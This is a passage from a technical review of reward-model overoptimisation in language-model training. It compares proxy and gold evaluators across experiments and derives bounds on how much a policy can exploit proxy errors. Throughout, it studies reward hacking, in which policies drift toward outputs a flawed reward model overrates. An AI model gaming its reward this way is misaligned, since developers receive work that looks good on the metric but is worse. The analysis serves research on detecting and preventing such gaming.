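At step 460, the policy trained against the off-the-shelf Thinking model was ahead, at 542. This is weak evidence that gold labels did harm in the long run, because ten steps earlier that policy was at 414 and the other policy was at 577. The fall from 803 is much larger than these fluctuations.

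Larger policies peaked sooner against the Thinking proxy. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130, while the two smallest were still near their best when the records ended. Gao and colleagues found that policy size made almost no difference to where the gold score peaked, but they measured this in KL divergence rather than in steps, and a larger policy may move further with each step.

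### Accuracy and results within one training run

The eight comparisons can't show why one format trains better policies than the other, because the two kinds of proxy differ both in whether they reason and in how they were trained. Training Answer-Only proxies with GRPO would help separate these two differences. So would training policies against the Thinking proxy that learned from Qwen3-32B's reasoning, but the researchers measured only that proxy's accuracy.

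One experiment avoids the problem by using a single proxy at different stages of its training. Raychev and colleagues saved the 4-billion-parameter Thinking proxy every 50 steps and trained a policy against each version. Agreement with gold rose at every stage, from 59.7% before training to 79.2% after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300. But the policy trained against the 250-step version was better than the one trained against the 300-step version.

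Both versions have the same format, size and training method, so none of these can explain the result. The result could still be due to chance, because each version was used to train only one policy, on fewer prompts than in the main experiment (40,000 instead of 90,000). The difference in agreement is also small, at 3 points. The result suggests that the last few points of agreement may not be worth having, but it doesn't show that a proxy with 65% agreement would do as well as one with 80%.

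A possible explanation is that the proxy kept learning features of the Reddit stories that are useless or misleading for judging stories written by a language model. Testing this would require data on agreement measured on the policy's own stories, which is missing for these runs.

### The size of the proxy

Increasing the size of the Answer-Only proxy kept improving the policy even when the proxy was larger than the policy. A 4-billion-parameter policy reached a peak gold Elo of 1,488 when trained against the 4-billion-parameter proxy, 1,549 against the 8-billion-parameter one and 1,719 against the 14-billion-parameter one. These ratings come from a fit that includes all the configurations, so the 1,488 is on a different scale from the earlier 961, which describes the same pairing of policy and proxy. The policy also benefited from larger Thinking proxies, but less consistently, peaking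 at 1,507 with the 8-billion-parameter proxy and 1,451 with the 14-billion-parameter one.

A proxy's size could outweigh its format. Over the five best checkpoints, the policy trained against the 8-billion-parameter Thinking proxy averaged 1,488, slightly above the 1,467 for the policy trained against the 4-billion-parameter Answer-Only proxy.

The researchers fitted the Elo ratings from all the runs as a linear function of the logarithms of policy and proxy size. Each doubling of the proxy goes with a gain of 136 Elo points for Answer-Only and 116 for Thinking. The fit accounts for 95% of the variation in ratings, but with six coefficients for 16 runs, a close fit was likely and is weak evidence about sizes outside the range tested.

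They also compared two ways of dividing 12 billion parameters between policy and proxy. The larger policy and smaller proxy did better with Answer-Only proxies (1,645 against 1,513), but the smaller policy and larger proxy did better with Thinking proxies (1,488 against 1,402). A developer therefore can't choose a proxy's size without also deciding how to train it.

### Dependence on one gold evaluator

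The gold evaluator is itself an Answer-Only Qwen3 model, which could favour the Answer-Only proxies. Raychev and colleagues suggest this could happen if fine-tuned models fall back on the preferences of their original models when judging unfamiliar stories, and if Answer-Only models have similar preferences. They propose comparing the gold evaluator with the original 32-billion-parameter model on both Reddit stories and policy stories, but haven't done so.

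A different model, Qwen3-235B, compared the best Answer-Only and Thinking policies on 40 prompts in each of two settings. The table shows Qwen3-235B's verdicts alongside the win rates implied by gold's Elo ratings. All the policies have 4 billion parameters.

| Proxies | Answer-Only win rate implied by gold Elo | Win rate with Qwen3-235B (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 4B | 69% | 17 of 40, or 42.5% (28.5% to 57.8%) |
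| 14B | 82% | 25 of 40, or 62.5% (47.0% to 75.8%) |

Overall, Answer-Only won 42 of 80 comparisons, or 52.5%, with an interval of 41.7% to 63.1%. The researchers reasonably call this inconclusive about which format is better. But both intervals in the table lie below the rates that gold's ratings imply, so the second evaluator's preference seems weaker than gold's. Part of the difference may come from choosing each policy's best checkpoint by its gold rating, which tends to exaggerate gold's preferences. The second evaluator also had different instructions and received each pair in only one order.

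Another reason for caution is that the stories were repetitive. With 4-billion-parameter proxies, 94% of the Answer-Only policy's stories at its peak began with the same line. Few readers would want that from a creative-writing model, yet the gold evaluator rated this policy well above the Thinking one.

This evidence weakens the claim that Answer-Only proxies train better writers. It weakens the claim about prediction less, because the same gold evaluator determined both the proxies' accuracy and the policies' ratings. Even if the gold evaluator is flawed, agreement with it on Reddit stories didn't predict which proxy would train the policy that the evaluator preferred.

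### Correlations across many reward models

Other researchers have tested the link between accuracy and training results without relying on this gold evaluator. They measure the accuracy of several reward models on a benchmark, use each model to improve a policy, and calculate the correlation between the models' accuracy and the resulting policies' performance. Pearson correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line, and Spearman correlation compares only their ranks. Both are 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relationship.

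#### Best-of-n and PPO

Accuracy predicts best-of-n results better than PPO results. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, reversing a different share of the training labels for each. Each model served in turn as the gold evaluator, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairings. For each pairing, they divided the gain in gold score from optimising against the proxy by the gain from optimising directly against the gold evaluator. Accuracy had a Spearman correlation with this ratio of 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO.

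The difference was much larger for mathematics. Accuracy on math pairs had a correlation of 0.61 with best-of-n results on math prompts, but only 0.15 with PPO results. Wen and colleagues suggest that this is because different kinds of prompts affect one another during PPO. This does not happen in best-of-n, which handles each prompt separately.

Proxies with similar accuracy could also behave differently as optimisation continued. When one of the ten models served as gold, optimising against any proxy with best-of-n hardly lowered the gold score, but when another did, the gold score clearly fell for nearly all proxies. Independent noise in a proxy's scores can't make the gold score fall, so some of the errors must have been of another kind.

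*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) reports an even closer link between benchmark scores and best-of-n results. In this benchmark, a reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four. Across 113 reward models, the score had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with results on seven tasks when each reward model chose from 16 responses.

They then used 17 reward models, all with 8 billion parameters, to train a policy with PPO. Training started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an openly released model that averaged 54.1 on their nine test tasks. The best-of-16 results come from a different set of tasks and can't be compared with the PPO results.

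| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built from Tulu models, with matching prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Same, deliberately trained on reversed preferences | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built from Llama 3.1 Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Built from Tulu models, with prompts from another dataset | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

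The three reward models built from Llama 3.1 Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and the best best-of-16 results, but they barely improved the policy in PPO. The best policy came from a reward model that scored only 55.6 on the benchmark. Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct both come from the same pretrained Llama model, so a difference in later training was enough to cause the poor PPO results, and weakening the KL penalty didn't fix them.

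Malik and colleagues also found that reward models give slightly higher scores to text from the models they were built from. The paper doesn't show that this bias caused the poor PPO results, but a benchmark with responses from many models would tend to average out this kind of error.

#### The choice of reward models

The correlation also depends heavily on which reward models the researchers include. Across all 17 in the PPO experiment, the published scores have a Pearson correlation of about 0.72 with the training results. Without the three that learned reversed preferences, the correlation is about −0.72. Accuracy easily identifies a very bad reward model, but among the other 14, higher scores went with worse policies because the highest scorers came from a different lineage than the policy. Among the nine from the policy's lineage, the correlation is −0.26, which is indistinguishable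 from zero with so few models.

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, had earlier found a negative correlation between scores on the original RewardBench and training results. They chose nine popular reward models with high RewardBench scores, so a strong positive correlation was unlikely. Their experiment is still valuable because people judged the policies.

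The researchers sampled 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each reward model scored all the responses, and the researchers paired its highest-scoring response to each prompt with a lower-ranked one to make training data for offline DPO. They put the nine resulting policies on Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), where users cast 12,190 votes between pairs of anonymous models.

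The reward models scored only responses that the starting policy had already written. The poor match between RewardBench and the votes therefore can't come from the policy finding, during training, new responses that the reward model overrated, as may have happened in the creative-writing experiments.

Frick and colleagues built a benchmark partly from earlier Arena votes, and it did much better, with a Pearson correlation of 0.77. But with only nine models, the usual 95% interval for that correlation is about 0.2 to 0.95. They also looked at many measures and kinds of prompts, and the best of many correlations tends to be higher than it would be in a new experiment.

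In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) used even fewer reward models, six in total. Their benchmark pairs two good answers, only one of which meets a particular user's needs. They tested each reward model on it and used each to improve a 0.5-billion-parameter policy. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored the policy's answers from 0 to 1 against each user's requirements. The starting policy averaged 0.14.

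| Reward model | Mean accuracy | Score after best-of-16 | Score after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4% | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| InternLM2 7B | 70.9% | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9% | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Skywork V2 1B | 66.9% | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Skywork V2 3B | 66.8% | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| Skywork V2 8B | 68.5% | 0.19 | 0.14 |

Accuracy had a Spearman correlation of 0.26 with the best-of-16 scores and 0.37 with the PPO scores. Two older personalised test sets had correlations of 0.14 or below. Six models are too few to support Ma and colleagues' conclusion that their benchmark faithfully predicts how a reward model will steer a policy. With six models, a rank correlation must be nearly 0.9 to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

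The smallest InternLM2 reward model is barely better than chance on the benchmark, but the policy trained against it was almost the best. Without this one model, the correlation between benchmark accuracy and PPO results rises to 0.9. The PPO runs also look unstable. The policy trained against the largest Skywork model scored 0.36 on lifestyle questions and below 0.05 on the other two subjects. The runs used no KL penalty, which may have allowed some policies to collapse.

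### Fixed tests that predict better

Some fixed test sets predict training results better than others, so part of the problem may be how researchers choose the pairs. Wen and colleagues ranked responses by gold score and built test sets from different parts of the ranking. For best-of-n, accuracy predicted results best when the test paired middling responses with poor ones. For PPO, the best tests paired good responses with middling ones, probably because PPO moves the policy further towards responses with high gold scores. A test made of easy pairs of good and bad responses would miss the errors that matter most for PPO.

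They also tried using responses only from the model they later trained. If unfamiliar responses were the main problem, this should have raised the correlation. For PPO, the Spearman correlation rose from 0.61 with the original RewardBench responses to 0.65, but for best-of-n it fell from 0.75 to 0.64. Sampling from the starting policy still doesn't reproduce the responses it will produce after training.

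Ranking five responses to each prompt instead of two raised the correlation for PPO only slightly, from 0.64 to 0.67. When the researchers held the number of pairwise comparisons fixed, the extra responses gave no significant advantage for PPO.

Frick and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy on its weaker categories of prompts predicted the votes better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. They suggest that training can exploit a weakness in any one area. The pattern is plausible, but it comes from the same nine models.

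### Larger reward models that trained worse policies

Several of these experiments include large reward models that did badly. In Frick and colleagues' study, users gave the lowest rating of the nine policies to the one trained against the largest reward model, Nemotron-4-340B-Reward. Its Arena score was 1,172, below the starting model's 1,178. The policy trained against Athene-RM-8B scored 1,209.

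Reward models from different families also differ in their data and training, so comparing them reveals little about the effect of size. Pairs from the same family are more informative. Athene-RM-70B produced a slightly better policy than Athene-RM-8B (1,216 against 1,209), though the difference is within the margin of error. InternLM2-20B produced a clearly worse policy than InternLM2-7B (1,173 against 1,204), even though the larger reward model was better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones (63% against 60%).

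The same 20-billion-parameter model also did worst in Ma and colleagues' experiment, which used a different policy, update rule and evaluator, so bad luck in a single run is an unlikely explanation. This suggests a defect in that reward model that developers couldn't have inferred from its size or its accuracy on correct answers.

These cases don't rule out a benefit from a larger reward model when the rest of the recipe stays the same. Raychev and colleagues' Answer-Only proxies are the clearest example, since larger ones trained better policies across the whole range of sizes. The Nemotron-Cascade researchers also got their best results from the largest of four reward models in one family, though they warn that the top scorer on RewardBench doesn't always train the best policy. Evidence against using accuracy to choose between recipes is therefore only weak evidence against using a larger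 reward model within the same recipe.

Malik and colleagues similarly advise developers to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model and apply it to a model from the policy's own lineage, instead of downloading the reward model itself. The recipe may work differently on a new base model, so developers would still need a short policy-training run to check the result.

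## How small the proxy's error must be for training to converge on what gold prefers

Agreement on a fixed test set doesn't guarantee a good policy, but a stricter condition on the proxy might. Researchers have proved guarantees of varying strength under several such conditions, only some of which a developer could check for a real reward model.

Training converges in the ordinary sense when the policy stops changing and the proxy score levels off. Whether this happens depends largely on the update rule and its settings. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) point out in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that reinforcement learning is known to settle on policies that aren't optimal even for the reward used in training. The guarantees below concern a second kind of convergence, in which the policy ends up close to the one that training on gold scores would have produced. If the policy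 settles on long, padded answers that the proxy overrates, training has converged, but not on what gold prefers.

### A small error on every response

The simplest condition is that the proxy score r and the gold score g differ by at most ε on every response to a prompt. With a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy for each score follows the formula for π* given earlier. Dividing one by the other gives

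π_r(y|x) / π_g(y|x) = exp((r − g)/β) · Z_g / Z_r

The first factor lies between exp(−ε/β) and exp(ε/β). Z_r and Z_g are sums over the same responses, and each term of one is within a factor of exp(ε/β) of the matching term of the other, so their ratio lies in the same range. Multiplying the two factors gives

exp(−2ε/β) ≤ π_r(y|x) / π_g(y|x) ≤ exp(2ε/β)

An ε of 0.1 is a small error that moves the predicted preference between two equally good responses from 50% to at most 55%. With β = 0.5, the gold-trained and proxy-trained policies' probabilities for any response differ by a factor of at most 1.49. With β = 0.05, the factor can reach 54.6, and a response that makes up 0.1% of the gold-trained policy's output could make up 5% of the proxy-trained policy's.

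#### How much gold value the error can cost

Policies with quite different probabilities can still be about equally good. Write V_g(π) for a policy's average gold score minus β times its KL divergence from the starting policy, and V_r(π) for the same quantity with the proxy score. The value lost by training on the proxy is

V_g(π_g) − V_g(π_r) = [V_g(π_g) − V_r(π_g)] + [V_r(π_g) − V_r(π_r)] + [V_r(π_r) − V_g(π_r)]

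The KL terms cancel in the first and third brackets, so each is an average difference between proxy and gold scores, which is at most ε. The second bracket can't be positive because π_r is the best policy for the proxy. The loss is therefore at most 2ε for any β, or 0.2 in the example. If training stops δ short of the proxy's optimum, the bound rises to 2ε + δ.

A strong penalty lowers the limit further. The loss equals β times the KL divergence of π_r from π_g, and this divergence is at most ε²/(2β²), so the loss is also at most ε²/(2β). With ε = 0.1, this bound is 0.01 at β = 0.5 and 0.1 at β = 0.05.

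A developer who only wants a high gold score therefore needs ε to be small compared with the score differences that matter. Getting the same behaviour that training on gold would have produced also requires ε to be small compared with β.

#### Why a developer can't check the condition

The condition must hold for every possible response, including gibberish that no test set contains. If a developer samples 1,000 responses from a policy and finds no error above ε, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of its responses with such errors is still about 0.3%, and optimisation may push the policy towards those responses. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, set this kind of condition aside because in many realistic cases a proxy's error can be arbitrarily large in some situations.

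The loss calculation suggests a weaker condition. Its first and third brackets average the error over responses that the two trained policies write, so an error on a response that neither policy writes adds nothing to the loss. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives a related identity, in which Z_r/Z_g equals the average of exp((r − g)/β) over the gold-trained policy's responses.

A developer can estimate the third bracket by applying the real judgment to a sample of the trained policy's responses. The first bracket is harder to estimate because it concerns good responses that the proxy underrates, and finding them would require a policy trained on gold.

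### How 99% agreement can lead to the worst response

High average agreement with gold does not guarantee that training converges on what gold prefers. For example, a prompt might have 200 equally likely responses whose gold scores are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and a proxy might match gold on all of them except the worst, which it scores just above 1. The proxy misorders only the 199 of 19,900 pairs that include the worst response, so it agrees with gold on 99% of pairs, and its average error is about 0.005. Yet a policy that fully optimises this proxy always writes the worst response.

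Best-of-n sampling fails whenever the sample includes that response. If the policy can draw the same response more than once, the chance of this is 1 − 0.995ⁿ.

| Samples (n) | Chance of returning the worst response | Average gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 4.9% | 0.87 |
| 14 | 6.8% | 0.87 |
| 50 | 22.2% | 0.76 |
| 200 | 63.3% | 0.37 |

The gold score peaks at 14 samples. From 138 samples on, it is below 0.5, so selecting by proxy score is worse than picking a response at random.

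This example also shows that the limit of 2ε can't be improved in general. Subtracting 0.5 from every proxy score leaves all policies unchanged and reduces the largest error to about 0.5. The limit is then about 1, which is how much gold score full optimisation loses.

### When the errors are independent noise

A proxy with much lower agreement can be safe if its errors are of a harmless kind. In the earlier model of independent, normally distributed noise, let ρ be the correlation between proxy and gold scores. For two randomly chosen responses, the gap in proxy score and the gap in gold score also have correlation ρ, and the chance that they have the same sign is

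agreement = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

The share of the proxy's gain that is real equals ρ². The table's last column gives the expected gold gain from best-of-16 sampling, in standard deviations of the gold score.

| Agreement | ρ | Real share of the proxy's gain | Gold gain, best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 0.66 | 44% | 1.17 |
| 83.2% | 0.86 | 75% | 1.53 |
| 95% | 0.99 | 98% | 1.74 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 100% | 1.77 |

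At 83.2% agreement, best-of-16 achieves 86% of the gain from selecting by gold score directly. More optimisation never lowers the expected gold score, even at 73% agreement.

Independent noise does even less harm in training with a KL penalty. The best policy weights each response by exp(gold/β) · exp(noise/β). Since the noise is independent of the gold score, the second factor doesn't change how often each gold score occurs. The policy therefore reaches the same average gold score as one trained on gold with the same β, but diverges further from the starting policy. At 83.2% agreement, its KL divergence is about a third larger.

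The falling gold scores in Gao and colleagues' experiments therefore suggest other kinds of error or, as the researchers add, noise with a differently shaped distribution.

### Errors with heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the shape of the error distribution can matter more than the average size of the error. The paper distinguishes light-tailed errors, where the probability of very large values falls at least exponentially fast, from heavy-tailed errors, where it falls more slowly.

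If the proxy's error is independent of the gold score, both are light-tailed, and gold scores have no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises the gold score without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high proxy score with almost no KL divergence, but their average gold score is no better than the starting policy's.

For example, suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t², so that one response in a million has an error above 1,000. If the policy changes only by making such responses 1% of its output, its average proxy score rises by at least 10. The KL divergence is only about 0.08 nats, so a KL penalty hardly discourages the change. The average gold score barely changes, because only 1% of the responses are different.

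Kwa and colleagues don't claim that training would find these policies, which are only one family of policies with high proxy scores. They also note that a bounded reward, such as the one in the Nemotron-Cascade experiments, prevents the problem.

To see which kind of tail occurs in practice, the researchers tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The smaller model's scores for random strings of tokens looked approximately normal. The larger model's scores looked approximately normal for text written by a chat model but were ambiguous for random strings. The researchers also searched for strings that the larger model would score very highly. Using the best of these 1% of the time would have required about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03, which is very unlike the heavy-tailed case.

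Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove it, since the researchers had no gold scores to subtract. They also think real errors probably depend on the gold score, which would violate the assumptions of the favourable theorem. In the 200-response example, the gold score collapses because the proxy's one error is on the worst response. Heavy tails can't be the cause there, since the scores are bounded.

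### Proxies that no policy could exploit

The strictest guarantee would cover every step that training might take. Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions unhackable if they never rank two policies in opposite orders. Training against an unhackable proxy could never raise the proxy score while lowering the gold score.

Even a proxy that ranks every response correctly can fail this test. For example, suppose responses A, B and C have gold scores of 2, 1 and 0 and proxy scores of 2, 1.5 and 0. A policy that writes A 60% of the time and C 40% of the time averages 1.2 on both scores. A policy that always writes B averages 1 on gold and 1.5 on the proxy, so the mixed policy ranks higher on gold but lower on the proxy.

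Skalse and colleagues prove that when a policy's probabilities can be changed slightly in any direction, some changes raise the proxy's score while lowering gold's. The only exceptions are when the proxy ranks all policies exactly as gold does, or when one of the two reward functions gives every policy the same score. The result also holds among policies close to the proxy's optimum and among nearly deterministic ones. By this standard, the proxy's error must be zero in every respect that affects how policies rank.

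The result is different for a finite set of policies, such as a training run's saved checkpoints. The researchers state that an unhackable proxy that isn't equivalent to gold always exists for such a set. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this theorem by requiring that the policies not all lie on one line, where each policy is a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each situation.

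A case with only two policies shows why the condition is necessary. If gold ranks the first policy higher, a proxy that also ranks it higher is equivalent to gold, one that ranks it lower is hackable, and one that ranks the two equally is trivial. Even with the correction, the theorem establishes only that a suitable proxy exists, not that training a reward model on comparisons will produce one.

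Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict, because a hackable proxy might never cause harm. Training may not reach the pairs of policies that proxy and gold rank differently, or the policies in those pairs may differ only slightly in gold score. They still conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable, and recommend validating any policy trained on them before deployment.

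### A guarantee based on correlation

Laidlaw and colleagues set a much weaker requirement, that the proxy's scores have a positive correlation ρ with gold scores on the starting policy's responses. A developer can estimate ρ from a sample of those responses. Laidlaw and colleagues say reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy gets a lower gold score than the starting policy.

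Their guarantee measures both gains in standard deviations under the starting policy:

gold gain ≥ (1/ρ) · [ proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²) ]

χ² is the chi-squared divergence, another measure of how far the policy has moved from π₀. It is the average of π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) over the trained policy's responses, minus 1.

The proof splits the standardised proxy score into ρ times the standardised gold score and √(1 − ρ²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with gold. A policy with divergence χ² can raise the average remainder by at most √χ², so any proxy gain beyond √(1 − ρ²)·√χ² must come from a higher gold score.

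We can check the guarantee on the 200-response example, where ρ is 0.97. Each row of the table describes a policy that chooses at random among the responses with the highest proxy scores.

| Responses kept | KL (nats) | χ² | Proxy gain | Guaranteed gold gain | Actual gold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.69 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| 20 | 2.30 | 9 | 1.56 | 0.86 | 1.40 |
| 4 | 3.91 | 49 | 1.70 | 0.00 | 0.85 |
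| 1 | 5.30 | 199 | 1.72 | −1.75 | −1.72 |

The guarantee correctly allows for the collapse in the last row and comes within 0.03 of the true loss. A developer can also use it to establish, without any more gold scores, that keeping 20 responses is safe.

This guarantee weakens quickly as the policy moves away from its starting point, because χ² is always at least exp(KL) − 1. At 10 nats, χ² is at least 22,000, so even with a correlation of 0.97, the proxy score would have to rise by 36 standard deviations before the formula guaranteed any gold gain. Reinforcement learning often goes further than 10 nats, where the guarantee is of little use. The guarantee also compares the policy with its starting point, so a policy can satisfy it and still be far from what training on gold would produce.

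Laidlaw and colleagues proposed penalising χ² divergence instead of KL divergence. They tested this on a language model, with a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. The starting policy had a true reward of 16.37. Training without a penalty lowered it to 9.16, while the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and the best χ² penalty raised it to 16.94.

These are medians of five runs. The difference between the penalties is smaller than the standard deviation of the KL runs (0.27), but the χ² runs varied much less (0.07). The researchers used the true reward to choose the best strength for each penalty, which a developer without a gold evaluator couldn't do.

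### A guarantee based on stopping early

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) avoid overoptimisation by stopping training before the gold score can fall. They treat each reward function as a vector and measure the proxy's error as the angle θ between the proxy and gold vectors, after removing differences that don't affect how policies rank. If the angle is zero, the two rewards rank all policies the same way.

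As training proceeds, the policy runs out of easy improvements, and each further change gains less proxy score. The rule is to stop when

proxy gain / distance moved < sin(θ) · length of the proxy vector

Before that point, every possible gold reward within the angle θ rises or stays level. Beyond it, at least one of them falls.

In the 200-response example, the angle is 14 degrees, because its cosine equals the correlation of 0.97. Suppose the policy starts with equal probabilities and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy score fastest. It gradually drops the responses with the lowest proxy scores, and the rule stops training when 77 remain, with an average gold score of 0.85. Continuing until 34 remained would have raised the average to 0.89, but training further would have lowered it to 0.

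The rule often lost more reward in Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, which used grid worlds and other small simulated environments. Without the rule, the true reward fell after an initial rise in 19.3% of cases. The rule prevented every such fall, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment.

Developers would also need an upper limit on the angle. If they set it too low, the policy may overoptimise as badly as it would without the rule. The angle is a poor measure for a language model because it gives equal weight to every possible response. Most of these responses are gibberish, so the angle would mainly reflect how the proxy and gold score gibberish.

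### Retraining the proxy on the policy's new responses

A developer can also correct the proxy's errors as training exposes them, by collecting new comparisons of the policy's responses and retraining the proxy. This reduces the third bracket in the calculation of the loss, which measures how much the proxy overrates the policy's responses. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that, for one method of repairing a proxy with feedback, the best policy for the repaired proxy scores at least as high as a reference policy on the true reward.

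Wolf and colleagues tested repeated retraining over four rounds. In each round, their gold evaluator labelled the latest policy's responses to 1,000 instructions, then they trained a new proxy and ran PPO for 6,000 steps. The best method trained each proxy on the comparisons from all rounds so far and restarted the policy from its original version every time.

Retraining helped considerably. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats. In the fourth round, it stayed positive even at large divergences, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was smaller.

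Part of the improvement came from more data, since the best method had four times as many comparisons by the last round. But proxies trained only on the newest comparisons also did much better than those from the first round, with no increase in data. Comparisons of the policy's latest responses therefore seem more useful than comparisons of its original ones.

Gains levelled off after three rounds, however, and some overoptimisation remained after four, whichever method the researchers used. In every round, the distance between the distributions of proxy and gold scores eventually grew again as the policy moved further away. Proxies of 160 million parameters did better than those of 70 million, especially when the researchers combined the proxies from several rounds, but they didn't eliminate overoptimisation either.

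Restarting the policy was important. When each round instead continued from the previous policy, the average gold score of a policy that had overoptimised in the second round stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Averaging the previous policy's weights with those of its starting point worked better, but the worst runs still didn't recover.

Gao and colleagues' formula for repeated retraining predicts diminishing returns. The gain grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so going from one round to two should add as much as going from two to four. Wolf and colleagues' experiment fits that general pattern but doesn't test the formula, because it ran every round at full length instead of dividing a fixed distance among the rounds. Each policy could therefore overoptimise before the next proxy was trained.

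Retraining also barely changes the first bracket. If the proxy underrates a kind of response that gold would score highly, the policy rarely writes it, so the new comparisons rarely include it. The proxy could become accurate on everything the policy writes while the policy remains well short of gold's optimum.

### Whether any reward-model size ends overoptimisation

None of these experiments found a reward-model size at which overoptimisation disappears. It occurred with every proxy from 3 million to 3 billion parameters in Gao and colleagues' fits, and with both sizes in the four-round experiment. Raychev and colleagues used proxies of up to 14 billion parameters and saw gold ratings fall, on average, between the best checkpoint and the last. Choosing the best checkpoint after seeing the ratings exaggerates this fall.

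The 72-billion-parameter reward model in the Nemotron-Cascade comparison supported long, stable training, but that does not establish that training would converge on what gold prefers. The gold score peaks later with larger proxies, so a run that ends while the score is still rising may have stopped just before the peak, or there may be no peak.

A proxy that matched its gold evaluator exactly would end overoptimisation by definition, but the policy could still exploit the gold evaluator's own mistakes. In their four other environments, Laidlaw and colleagues trained a policy directly on the true reward to show the best achievable result. They left that comparison out for their language model because, with enough optimisation, a policy could also hack the larger reward model that served as the gold evaluator.

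## Whether different update rules give the same result as the reward model improves

Most of the guarantees above concern the best policy for a given proxy and do not cover how training reaches it. Different update rules can produce different policies from the same proxy. If these differences shrink as the proxy gets closer to gold, results obtained with one rule should carry over to others when the reward model is good. If the differences persist, findings such as those from Raychev and colleagues' comparison of proxy formats, which used only online DPO, may not hold for PPO or GRPO.

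### What the rules share when the reward is perfect

PPO with a KL penalty and DPO can both target the policy π* given earlier. The starting policy, β and the scores determine π* uniquely, so any two update rules that reach it give the same result, even if the scores are badly wrong. As the proxy's largest error shrinks to zero, π* approaches the policy that the gold scores would give.

Some common update rules have a different target, even with gold scores as the reward. GRPO divides each reward by the standard deviation of its group. If the KL penalty is a separate term, as in the original method, the division doesn't change it, so the effective β for each prompt is β times that standard deviation. With β = 0.1, the effective β is 0.05 on a prompt whose rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5, and 0.2 on a prompt where the standard deviation is 2.

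Online DPO reaches π* only if its labels reflect how much higher the proxy scores one response than the other. When the labels record only which response scored higher, they represent each preference as certain. The loss then keeps falling as the policy makes the winner more probable relative to the loser, so only the length of training limits how far the policy moves.

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores. Its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹, where u is a response's rank from 0 to 1. This equals n·exp((n−1)·log u), which is the formula for π* with log u as the reward and β = 1/(n−1). Best-of-n therefore matches KL-penalised training exactly only when gold scores increase linearly with log u, but the difference can be very small. If gold scores are uniform between 0 and 1, best-of-16 averages 0.9412, and the best possible policy with the same KL divergence averages 0.9413. Aouad and colleagues similarly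 found that one law fitted both best-of-n and exponential tilting.

### PPO and best-of-n against the same proxies

Gao and colleagues compared PPO with best-of-n to see whether they overoptimise in the same way. The most obvious difference was that PPO diverged much further from the starting policy, as measured by KL divergence. Doubling n adds at most 0.7 nats, because best-of-n only selects among responses sampled from the starting policy. Each PPO step starts from the policy that the previous step produced, and without a penalty, doubling the number of steps roughly quadrupled the divergence.

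The methods looked more alike when the researchers plotted gold score against proxy score. At first PPO needed a larger rise in proxy score than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, but its gold score peaked higher.

With a perfect proxy, the two scores would always be equal, so all methods would follow the same line on this plot. A better proxy must therefore bring the curves closer together. But two methods on the same line can still differ in how far along it they get and how much compute they need.

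In runs with a 1.2-billion-parameter policy and proxy reward model, Gao and colleagues found that the strength of the KL penalty did not change the gold score a policy reached at a given KL divergence. A stronger penalty worked like stopping training early. It also raised the proxy score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores.

PPO separately limits how far each update moves the policy from its recent versions, and this limit seemed to cause less overoptimisation than the explicit penalty. The researchers couldn't explain why and warn that the result may depend heavily on PPO's settings.

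### Which errors attract a policy gradient

PPO and GRPO are policy-gradient methods, which raise or lower a response's probability according to its advantage. Shang and colleagues analyse a simplified version to find out which proxy errors do harm. Their policy gives each response a logit, a number that determines its probability once the policy has exponentiated and normalised all the logits. If responses have no features in common, a response's logit changes at the rate

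probability of the response × its advantage

A response therefore gains quickly only if it is both fairly probable and better than average.

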